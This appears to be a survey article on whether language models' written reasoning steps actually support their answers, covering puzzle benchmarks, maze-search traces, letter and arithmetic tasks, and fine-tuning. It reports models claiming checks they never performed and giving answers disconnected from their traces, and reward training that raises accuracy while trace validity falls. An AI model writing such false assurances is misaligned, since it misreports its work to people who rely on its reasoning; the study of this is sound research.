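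The model's version gives a false count, and the stated facts cannot all be true, because one cell cannot hold four mines. The total number of mines also gives no reason to pick this cell. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was imitating an example in its prompt, where similar wording correctly followed from a cell with one adjacent mine. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the examples too. When Li and colleagues removed the example closest to GPT-4's successful deductions, the share of coherent traces fell by 90%.

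Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 had the basic abilities but did not combine them into a coherent deduction. The evidence that it had those abilities is weak. Minesweeper deductions depend on counting neighbors, and a model that counts them correctly about a third of the time lacks a necessary skill. Poor counting could explain many of the broken arguments, even if the model had no separate difficulty combining steps.

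### Right answers without a valid trace

*SATBench* compares answers and steps on a larger scale. Each of its 2,100 puzzles is a short story with a list of conditions, about 21 on average, and the model must decide whether they can all hold at once. It must also give an arrangement that meets every condition if it answers "satisfiable", or explain the conflict if it answers "unsatisfiable". The study scored the answers of 22 models but the traces of only five, all large. The smallest, QwQ, has 32 billion parameters.

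| Model | Satisfiable: right answer (%) | Satisfiable: valid trace (%) | Unsatisfiable: right answer (%) | Unsatisfiable: valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

If the trace scores are shares of all puzzles, as the answer scores are, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no valid arrangement for 44% of its correct "satisfiable" answers. The corresponding figure for its correct "unsatisfiable" answers is 8%. Some of this gap may come from the judge, GPT-4o, which was told to treat anything the trace did not mention as false. In a human check, its main error was to overlook part of an arrangement and reject a sound trace. But it judged 93% of the checked traces correctly, so its errors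 are unlikely to explain most of a 37-point drop.

The study attributes the gap to a habit of answering "satisfiable" without finding an arrangement. The answer scores on the hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions, show how strong this habit can be. The last column below assumes that every reply was either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so a wrong answer to an unsatisfiable puzzle was "satisfiable".

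| Model | "Satisfiable" when true (%) | "Satisfiable" when false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 16.4 |

Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o answered "satisfiable" about equally often whether or not it was true. Their answers were therefore almost useless for telling which puzzles were satisfiable, so the reasoning steps they wrote cannot have helped much. This bias toward answering "satisfiable" regardless of the puzzle is not confined to small models, since GPT-4o has it too, but DeepSeek-R1 does not.

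Sudoku answers are much harder to guess. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) generated 2,293 puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid, where every row, column and 2 × 3 box must contain the numbers 1 to 6. They gave all the puzzles to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a sample of 100 to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each open model solved at most one puzzle, while o1-preview solved 59 of its 100. The prompt asked for only the final grid, so the open models' results are not evidence about their reasoning steps.

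Only o1-preview had to explain its solutions, on a separate set of 20 puzzles, of which it solved 65%. Two people from a group of three, all connected with the project, rated whether each explanation justified the solution. They answered "yes" in 5% of the 40 ratings, "maybe" in 52.5% and "no" in 42.5%. Wrong solutions account for some of the low ratings, because no explanation can justify a wrong grid. But even the 13 correct solutions received at most two "yes" ratings out of 26. The raters usually complained that the model named the right digit for a cell without saying why it belonged there.

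These explanations may differ from the reasoning the model used to solve the puzzles, since OpenAI does not release o1-preview's full reasoning trace. The ratings show that the explanations rarely support the answers, but not whether the hidden reasoning does.

### Small models beside larger ones

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) judged the reasoning steps of small models. They took 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants that change the answer. They tested six closed models and five open ones, including Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To judge the steps, they collected ten traces from each open model and had GPT-4o split each step into a premise and a conclusion and check both. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 71% of cases.

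Across the five open models, about 46 to 51% of the steps were sound, 25 to 35% reached a wrong conclusion, and 17 to 19% only restated a clue or an earlier finding. Fewer than 6% reached a right conclusion from a faulty premise. The share of sound steps was almost the same for all five models, although Qwen 2.5 7B answered 49.7% of the variants correctly and Mistral 7B only 22.1%. Perhaps the errors that affect the answer come at different points in the traces. The steps may also differ in ways the figures don't show, because the figures come from ten traces per model and a judge that disagrees with people on more than a quarter of the labels.

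Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, compared small and large models on zebra puzzles, including 4,250 newly generated ones in grids of up to 7 × 7. They scored the share of cells each model filled correctly, but not its reasoning steps. In their counting task, Dai and Fan ran each model with written reasoning switched on and with it switched off, and measured the longest row it could usually count correctly.

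The table lists the results for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters alongside those for some larger models from the same studies. *Phantom Recall* does not give the sizes of its other three open models, so the table leaves them out.

| Study and measure | Under 10 billion parameters | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *SATBench*: right answers (guessing gives 50%) | Llama 3.1-8B 38.5%; DeepSeek-Distill-7B 44.7%; Qwen3-1.7B 54.0%; Qwen3-4B 62.7%; Qwen3-8B 63.2% | Llama 3.1-70B 58.0%; Qwen3-14B 66.3%; Qwen3-235B 68.6%; o4-mini 89.4% |
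| Maiya and colleagues: Sudoku grids solved | Mistral-7B 0%; Llama 3.1-8B 0%; Gemma-2-9B 0.04% | Llama 3.1-70B 0.04%; o1-preview 59% (100 puzzles) |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues: altered puzzles solved | Mistral 7B 22.1%; Qwen 2.5 7B 49.7% | GPT-4o 29.5%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%; o3 59.7% |
| Beyer and Reed: cells correct, easiest kind of clue | Mistral-7B 20%; Llama 3.1-8B 30%; Qwen 2.5-7B 38% | Qwen 2.5-72B 29%; Llama 3.1-70B 51%; Llama 3.3-70B 57% |
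| Dai and Fan: items counted, reasoning off and on | Qwen3.5-9B 35 and 26 | Qwen3.5-35B 42 and 53 |

Size helps, but not consistently. In *SATBench*, Qwen3-4B outperforms the much larger Llama 3.1-70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B does better than GPT-4o on the altered riddles. Training evidently makes a large difference. These 2025 results predate the strongest current models of any size.

Two of the small models in *SATBench* score well below 50%, probably because they often failed to give either of the two possible answers in the required form. If each answer is correct for half the puzzles, bias towards one answer cannot explain these scores, because a model that always gave the same answer would still score 50%.

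Qwen3.5-9B did worse at counting when it wrote out steps, but this may be measurement noise, since repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, about the size of the drop. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan measured with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero.

### Four ways in which steps fail

The studies describe four recurring kinds of failure. In some, the steps are disconnected from the answer, while in others the answer follows from incorrect steps. The best counts come from Dai and Fan, who classified 1,002 traces with the help of a language model. They did not separate the traces by model size, so the counts do not show which failures are more typical of small models.

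The idle trace of the knights-and-knaves puzzle restates the rules without deducing anything. Of Dai and Fan's 697 wrong-answer traces, 47 contained no checkable work, only descriptions of a method or assurances that the result was correct. The steps of such a trace are disconnected from its answer. The restated clues in *Phantom Recall* are less serious, because they make up under a fifth of the steps and a sound proof usually repeats some of its premises. The Sudoku explanations are similar to idle traces, except that they name digits instead of repeating rules. A reader can copy the solution from them, but has to solve the puzzle again to learn why it is right.

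When a model copies a known solution, its steps are usually wrong but still support its answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered a classic puzzle in which three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. In the original, the ants avoid a collision only when all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants go clockwise, so the probability is 0. Large models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all answered 3/4 by repeating the original argument, which supports that answer but doesn't apply to the altered puzzle.

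Some cases like this are not clearly recall. The altered puzzle says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one of the models explained that it read this as picking a direction at random. This misreads the intended puzzle, but it is a reasonable guess at what the oddly worded sentence means. Another altered puzzle offers a condemned man a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the familiar version it is three years, so the lions are dead. One large model kept the familiar answer and justified it by claiming that lions would be dead or harmless after three days. The model invented this false premise, so its steps are again wrong but connected to the answer.

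Beyer and Reed found stronger evidence of recall. They took two famous zebra puzzles whose solutions appear on many websites and replaced the people, pets, drinks and so on, leaving the logic unchanged. The GPT models filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly, but did hardly better than chance when all five categories were replaced. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B were close to chance on every version, including the originals, so they showed no sign of having memorized the solutions. They also had trouble producing a grid in the required format, so their scores may understate what they had memorized. Small models may copy whole solutions less often because they have memorized fewer of them.

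When a model copies only the wording of an argument, its steps can fail to support its answer. GPT-3.5's Minesweeper trace is a borderline case. It uses the copied phrase "it is logical to deduce" to link its conclusion to a fact about the total number of mines, but that fact does not support the conclusion. A reader could repair the argument by noticing that a mine next to the 4 has to be in an unopened cell, but the model did not say this.

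A trace that claims checks it does not contain is harder to classify. One model in Dai and Fan's study had to count 37 items and answered 36. It wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but its trace contained no counting. If a reader accepts that sentence, the answer follows, so in a literal sense the trace supports the answer. But the sentence only repeats the answer and adds an assurance that it is accurate. A rule checker should discard such assurances for the same reason it discards restated clues, and then nothing connects the steps to the answer.

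In another 57 of the wrong-answer traces, the model named a number before it began to count and then wrote checks that all agreed with it. Such checks are more deceptive because they contain visible work. Agreement between several methods is normally good evidence, but here the model had already stated the number when it wrote each check. The trace is wrong but connected if a check contains a false count that leads to the number, and disconnected if the check only states that the results agree. The invalid "satisfiable" traces in *SATBench* have the same ambiguity. The published scores do not separate traces that give an arrangement and falsely say it meets a condition, which is an error a program can locate, from traces that give no arrangement and so leave nothing to test.

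When a model stops deducing and guesses, its steps don't support the answer, even if the guess is right. In the counting study, one large model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was the correct number. A blind guess would almost never be right, so the model must have reached the number some other way. Dai and Fan found 80 correct answers on rows longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of those traces contained no actual counting.

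A longer visible count does not guarantee that the steps support the answer either. The largest group in Dai and Fan's classification contains 247 wrong-answer traces in which the model copied out or numbered the items and then counted its own copy. Of these, 125 stopped at a round number and 96 ran past the true end of the row. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that this had only been a simulation. When a model answers with the number at which its list ended, the answer follows from the list, but the list itself is wrong because it no longer matches the row in the question.

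Some traces fit none of the four kinds because the answer contradicts the steps. In *Probing Large Language Models in Reasoning and Translating Complex Linguistic Puzzles*, Lin, Shih and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 example sentences in unfamiliar languages, had it work out a small grammar and dictionary, and then asked it to translate new sentences. Its translations sometimes contradicted the rules it had just written. For Kabyle, a language of northern Algeria, it decided that "gh" marked the first person in the past tense and then broke this rule in its translation. The study tested no small models, and because the solver has to infer the rules of these puzzles, a program cannot check them as it can in Sudoku.

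GPT-4 sometimes inferred a wrong rule but reached the right translation by ignoring it. In other cases it ignored a correct rule and got the translation wrong. On 28 of these puzzles, it gave an exactly correct translation 21.7% of the time when it answered directly and 18.3% when it wrote its reasoning first. Lin and colleagues suggest that incomplete rules may have distracted it. The difference is small, but it fits the other evidence that a model can have a better answer available than the one its written steps would lead to.

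## Small models trained from scratch on steps that can be checked

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on. When it gives a better answer than its steps would lead to, the answer could come from memory or from computation that it did not write down. Researchers can control what a model memorizes by training a small one from scratch and choosing every example. A program writes the steps in the training data, and a checker replays the steps that the trained model produces. Researchers can also corrupt the training steps and measure how much worse the answers become.

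### Learning to search a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell is either free or a wall. A plan is correct if it leads from the start to the goal through adjacent free cells, even if a shorter path exists.

The steps come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It scores each cell by adding the number of moves taken from the start to an estimate of the moves remaining, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. When the goal moves to the closed list, A\* follows the links between cells back to the start to get the path.

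The program prints one line for each operation. If the start is in column 1, row 3 and the goal is in column 2, row 5, a trace might begin like this:

> create 1 3 c0 c3
>
> close 1 3 c0 c3
>
> create 1 4 c1 c2

The last line adds the cell in column 1, row 4 to the open list. That cell is one move from the start and at least two from the goal.

The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced them to about 380 million parameters. Their training started from random weights. One model learned from 500,000 tree mazes, which have no loops, so only one route joins any two cells without doubling back. Another learned from 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Each example contained the maze, the A\* trace and a correct plan.

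On new tree mazes, the tree-maze model gave a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans followed a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2% of new random-wall grids, and 81.1% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also checked the 15- to 175-million-parameter models from an earlier maze study, Searchformer, and again found correct plans after invalid traces.

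Their checker replays each trace, updates the two lists and reports the first error. The table gives the results for all responses, right and wrong, on five kinds of maze. The tree-maze model solved no mazes of two of these kinds, and those two probably account for much of the malformed text.

| First error in the trace | Tree-maze model (%) | Random-wall model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | 35.8 | 31.1 |
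| Closes a cell that is not on the open list | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Plan differs from the path the trace found | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Explores a wall | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Never closes the goal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Closes a cell twice | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Opens a cell that is not a neighbor | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| No error | 42.6 | 39.7 |

The mismatches in the third row are the clearest cases of disconnected steps. In each, the trace follows the rules of A\* and reaches the goal, but the model then writes a different path. For the tree-maze model, the published figures imply that correct plans with any kind of invalid trace made up only about 1.7% of responses, so at least three quarters of its mismatches ended in a wrong plan, like the contradicted trace of the knights-and-knaves puzzle.

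The other errors are weaker evidence of whether a trace supports its answer. For example, a trace that explores one wall cell in a far corner of the maze is invalid, but a reader may still be able to follow it to the goal.

### Longer searches

Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 tree mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and tested it on shorter and longer searches.

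| Length of the A\* trace (tokens) | Correct plans (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

They conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. The last figure is based on only 81 correct plans. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. At five tokens per operation, the longest traces contain 800 to 900 operations. A model that got fewer than one in a thousand operations wrong would still produce an invalid trace about half the time on traces that long.

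Length explains only part of the drop, though. If the model made errors at the same rate per operation as on familiar lengths, validity would have fallen from 87.9% to roughly 78%. It fell further, so the model evidently makes more errors per operation on searches longer than those it trained on.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In the study's best-known experiment, each maze in the training data keeps its correct plan but is paired with a trace from another maze. The trace still looks like A\*, but its start, goal and walls are different. The table shows how often each model found a correct plan and, in brackets, the share of those plans that had valid traces.

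| Training data | Tree mazes (%) | Mazes with long corridors (%) | Caves (%) | Random walls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes, plans only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tree mazes, correct traces | 79.9 (97.7) | 54.0 (92.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 (0) | 52.6 (0) | 11.7 (0) | 0.2 (0) |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 (89.0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 62.1 (85.2) | 56.2 (81.1) |
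| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 (0) | 29.0 (0) | 95.4 (0) | 89.1 (0) |

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models with correct traces, and in several cases much better. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall comparison from different random starting values, the swapped model again did better.

The result shows that a model can write steps unrelated to the problem and still answer correctly, and that a model that writes such steps can answer far better than one that writes none. It does not show that the model with correct traces ignores them. The swapped traces were unrelated to the problem by design, so the model with those traces had to find its path some other way.

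It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. The extra tokens may let the model do more computation before it gives the plan. Replacing steps with dots did not help the model that Wei and colleagues tested, but the maze study included no comparable test with filler. The traces may also teach the model general facts about the grid, such as which coordinates are next to each other. The advantage of irrelevant traces over training on plans alone disappeared in a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters.

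The swapped models may outperform those with correct traces partly because they produce fewer malformed or unfinished responses. The random-wall model with correct traces produced malformed text in 31.1% of its responses, compared with 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. Many responses in the study reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a solution. A trace that has to match the maze is harder to write than one that only has to look like A\*, and a model that goes wrong in the trace may never reach the plan.

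Mixing correct traces with traces swapped in from other mazes gave worse results than using either kind alone. With 50,000 tree mazes, models solved 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% when half were and 60.0% when three quarters were. Accuracy recovered as the data approached fully swapped, where it matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. In simpler terms, nothing in the maze indicates whether a relevant trace is coming, so a model trained on mixed data has to learn to find the path both with and without the trace's help.

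### Rewarding correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further with reinforcement learning. Each model attempted each maze several times, and training made the attempts that ended in a correct plan more likely, whatever their traces contained.

On tree mazes, the random-wall model's share of correct plans rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of those correct plans with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. Correct plans with valid traces fell from about 36% to 33% of all tree-maze problems, so the entire net gain came from plans with invalid traces. Across all the test mazes, the share of the model's traces in which the first error was closing a cell that had never been opened rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have learned to leave out bookkeeping lines that it doesn't need.

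The tree-maze model did not follow this pattern. Its accuracy on tree mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its trace validity stayed at 97 to 98%. So trace validity can fall when only the plan is rewarded, but it doesn't always. The swapped tree-maze model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, the highest of any model on tree mazes, and it still produced no valid traces.

### Longer traces and harder mazes

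Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of each model's trace with the length of the trace that A\* needs for the same maze, to test whether a long trace means that a model is working harder on a hard problem, as people often assume. Over all the test mazes, the two lengths had almost no linear correlation for the tree-maze model (*r* = 0.01). Palod (2025) reports similar results in *Performative Thinking?* and attributes the few correlations that do appear to problems that resemble the training data.

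The detailed figures fit that explanation better than the claim that length is unrelated to difficulty. On tree mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, so harder mazes almost always got longer traces. A few extremely long traces can greatly weaken a linear correlation without changing the ranking much. On random-wall grids, where this model solved nothing, the rank correlation was 0.02. The same model also solved only 5 of 100 trivial problems with no maze, and often exceeded its token limit on them. Trace length can thus reflect the difficulty of a familiar problem, but on an unfamiliar one it may only show that the model can't solve it.

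### Rules for rearranging letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task to study unfamiliar problems. The model receives a few letters and two commands. F1 shifts each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the correct step is NCCY and the answer is CCYN. A third command, F3, reverses the letters.

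Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. On pairs of commands from the training data, the models got every step and answer right. On new pairs, the steps and the answers often came apart:

| Pairs in training | New pair | Correct step (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100 | 0.01 |
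| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100 | 9.19 |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer after a correct step may still follow from the trace, so it does not prove that the step and the answer are disconnected. In one published example, a model trained only on F1 F2 was given HUSP with F1 F1. It wrote the correct letters, UHFC, but then named F2 instead of F1 as the next command and answered HFCU, which is the result of applying F2 to UHFC. If the step scores count only the letters, many of the wrong answers in the table could have the same cause.

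The third row has a similar explanation. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model that applies them in the order it learned reaches the right answer even when the question gives the other order. A trace that goes from APPL to NCCY to CCYN does support its answer, although Zhao and colleagues call such traces unfaithful.

Another example better illustrates a step disconnected from its answer. A model trained only on four-letter strings was given IGLLQ and had to apply F1, then F2. It wrote TYY as its step and answered TYYV. The answer does not follow from the step, because applying F2 to TYY gives YYT. But TYYV is the right answer for IGLL, the first four letters of the question, so the model had worked out most of the problem correctly without showing it in the written step.

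Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data, and they report the same pattern in two pretrained models after fine-tuning. The experiments support the claim of brittleness, but the training data give the models little chance to learn anything more general. If every example uses F1 and then F2, a model can ignore the commands and still be right every time. Training on three of the four possible pairs is not much better. Adding a small number of examples of the new pair, only 0.015% of the data, was enough for the model to learn it quickly.

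### Arithmetic with many kinds of problem

Richer training data can produce steps that carry over to longer problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated word problems about quantities that depend on each other and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on them from scratch. Problems with 15 operations alone have at least 7 billion solution patterns, so the models could not have memorized them.

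The problems make little sense as stories, which stops a model from relying on everyday knowledge. In one, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh has.

All results are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small. The solution gives each quantity a letter:

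- Ilea per manatee: *w* = 18.
- Manatees per marsh: *A* = 3 + *w* = 21.
- Salivary glands per manatee: *Q* = *A* = 21.
- Organs per manatee: *m* = *Q* + *w* = 39, which leaves 16.
- Organs per marsh: *z* = *A* × *m* = 336, which leaves 14.

The walruses are irrelevant, and the problem doesn't include the total number of organs per manatee. The model has to work out which quantities it needs and in what order.

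After training on problems with up to 15 operations, a 12-layer model solved 99.3% of new problems with 15 operations and 77.9% of those with 23. It almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. Ye and colleagues saw this as a sign of planning and looked for the plan with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Before the model wrote its first step, the probe classified quantities as necessary or unnecessary with 99.8% accuracy on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation ones. The same kind of probe did worse on an untrained network, so the information came from the model's training.

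The probe also predicted some of the model's mistakes. Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of some problems, and the model then sometimes computed quantities that the new question did not require. In one test it computed 332 of these, and the probe had marked 227 of them as necessary before the model wrote its first step.

These results count against the view that small models only imitate the look of a solution. They also show that traces are incomplete, because the model selects the quantities before it writes anything and the trace contains only the result. Depth seems to matter for this selection. Averaged over all the tests, a narrow 20-layer model scored 94.0%, while a much wider 4-layer model scored 68.6%.

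### The arithmetic study again, with the traces checked

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same size on the same problems. Two of its authors also worked on the maze study. The model trained on correct traces wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. It was weaker than the model of Ye and colleagues and solved 58.0% of the 23-operation problems, so a better model might show a smaller gap between right answers and valid traces. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which checks proofs with the program Lean, reports a similar pattern. Right verdicts often came without a correct trace, although all 52 valid proofs came with the right verdict.

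At 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues found 750 invalid traces behind right answers. The checker could not read 352 of them because they did not follow the format closely enough. Another 377 used the wrong quantity in some step, and none contained an arithmetic error. In the manatee problem, a model might write *m* = *A* + *w* instead of *Q* + *w*. The result is still 16, because *A* and *Q* are both 21, but the number of manatees per marsh has nothing to do with the number of organs in a manatee. A reader who accepts that step gets to the right answer, so the trace supports it, as the flawed trace in the knights-and-knaves puzzle does. Half of the invalid traces therefore contain a wrong step but still support the answer.

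Puduppully and colleagues also question whether short solutions are evidence of planning. The training problems always ask for the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so a model that only computes toward the end of the chain appears to select the steps it needs. When they asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the unnecessary steps led toward the last quantity, which the original question had asked for.

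This shows that the model tends to compute toward the end of the chain. But more than 90% of the traces behind correct answers contained nothing unnecessary, even when 6 to 15 irrelevant sentences were available. The model mostly responds to the question, and the experiment does not affect the evidence from the probes.

Their most useful results come from corrupting the training traces. For some models, they randomly shuffled the tokens in the first sentences of each trace.

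| Training traces | 15 operations: right answers (%) | 20 operations (%) | 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Trace from another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Always answering 0 scores about 15%, so the last two rows are close to useless on long problems. Traces swapped in from another problem did slightly worse than no trace, the opposite of what happened in the mazes. Swapped traces provide just as much extra text, so room to compute cannot be enough by itself. The model hardly needs a trace on short problems. With swapped traces, it still correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably by working out the answer internally.

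The difference may come from the form of the answers. A maze plan is a long list of cells, and the model can work out each cell from the previous ones as it writes, whereas an arithmetic answer is a single number that the model has to work out before writing it. This explanation is incomplete, because the maze model trained on plans alone also wrote them cell by cell and solved only 10.0% of mazes.

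None of the scrambled traces from these models passed the checker, yet mild scrambling did not hurt performance. The scrambled opening still contains names and values from the problem, and the sentences after it are intact. A trace can therefore score zero for validity and be unreadable in places but still carry the information that the model needs.

### When the answer follows the written step

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) changes a model's written step to test whether the answer depends on it. The three-layer models learned to solve expressions in two stages, using remainders after division by 97. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model writes 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. If the researchers change the 18 to 50, a model that uses the written step will answer 31, while one that works directly from the question will still answer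 96.

Models trained on clean data almost always gave answers that followed the altered step. The data did not require this, because using the written step and working directly from the question give the same answer when every step is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favors the simpler rule, and using the written step leaves one operation instead of two. Consistent with this, models relied more firmly on the step when the question contained an additional operation.

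They then put random errors into the steps of the training data while leaving the final answers correct. Up to a certain error rate, the models kept using the step. Above that rate, they learned to skip the step and answer from the question. With errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions, a single model used the step early in training, then its answers became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and eventually it ignored the step.

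Swapped traces are the extreme case of such errors, since no step in them is related to the answer. A model trained on them can only work from the question, so its success is poor evidence of how a model trained on correct traces reaches its answers. The maze model trained on correct traces may well have used its traces most of the time, even though 8.2% of its responses gave a different path from the one its trace led to. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report changing a cell in one of its traces to see whether the plan changed too.

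## Fine-tuning small models on copied steps and on rewards

To prepare a small language model for a single task, developers usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. They take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it further on a narrower set of examples. Even before fine-tuning, such a model can often answer a question without writing any steps. Two common kinds of fine-tuning are imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce text that a teacher wrote, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text and training favors the attempts that earn a reward. In their standard forms, neither method checks whether the answer follows from the steps.

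### What imitation scores

In distillation, a larger model writes steps and answers, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. Training lowers a penalty. For a question *x*, a teacher's trace *t* and a teacher's answer *a*, the penalty is

*L* = −log *p*(*t* | *x*) − log *p*(*a* | *x*, *t*),

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to the text. Each term is a sum over tokens. The term for the trace is low if the model would have written the teacher's steps itself. The term for the answer is low if the model would have written the teacher's answer after reading the question and those steps.

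Neither term depends on how the model arrives at the answer. Suppose a model has read the sound trace of the knights-and-knaves puzzle and gives the last word, "knave", a probability of 0.9. Its penalty for that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whether it took the word from the step "B is a knave" or recognized the puzzle from the question. If the teacher wrote the idle trace, the loss penalizes the model for giving better steps a higher probability.

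The penalty also never applies to the model's own traces. During imitation, the model always answers after the teacher's steps, but in use it answers after its own steps, which may contain errors the teacher never made. The answer also has little weight if every token counts equally. In a 1,000-token trace with a five-token answer, the answer makes up 0.5% of the scored tokens.

A model trained to imitate reasoning steps can still learn to base its answer on them. If the steps make the answer easier to predict, using them lowers the training loss, and the arithmetic models of Wang and colleagues did use them when the training steps were clean. Whether a pretrained model does so depends largely on how hard the answer is to find without the steps.

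### Correct and incorrect traces with the same answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on questions that come with a passage. The questions in CoTemp QA are about overlapping dates in people's lives, those in Microsoft MARCO are real search queries, and those in Facebook bAbI test skills such as counting and simple deduction. A program wrote each training trace in two parts, the category of the question and the facts needed to answer it.

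One CoTemp question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked during his time at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the relation as "during" and supports the answer, the History Museum of Armenia, by citing his job there from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the program picked a wrong category and wrong facts but kept the right answer.

The table compares models trained on answers alone, on correct traces and on incorrect traces. The step scores show category accuracy first, then fact accuracy.

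| Data set and model | Answers alone: right answers (%) | Correct traces: right answers (%) | Correct traces: steps (%) | Incorrect traces: right answers (%) | Incorrect traces: steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Llama | 44.7 | 39.6 | 39.1, 79.4 | 45.6 | 18.8, 73.6 |
| CoTemp, Qwen | 60.3 | 52.9 | 47.1, 79.0 | 63.9 | 20.4, 56.9 |
| MARCO, Llama | 33.4 | 33.7 | 59.9, 21.4 | 28.9 | 20.0, 43.9 |
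| MARCO, Qwen | 3.4 | 26.3 | 60.4, 40.6 | 20.3 | 6.9, 52.5 |
| bAbI, Llama | 96.5 | 94.4 | 61.7, 24.7 | 86.2 | 3.5, 0 |
| bAbI, Qwen | 97.9 | 94.4 | 60.6, 24.7 | 95.2 | 17.8, 0 |

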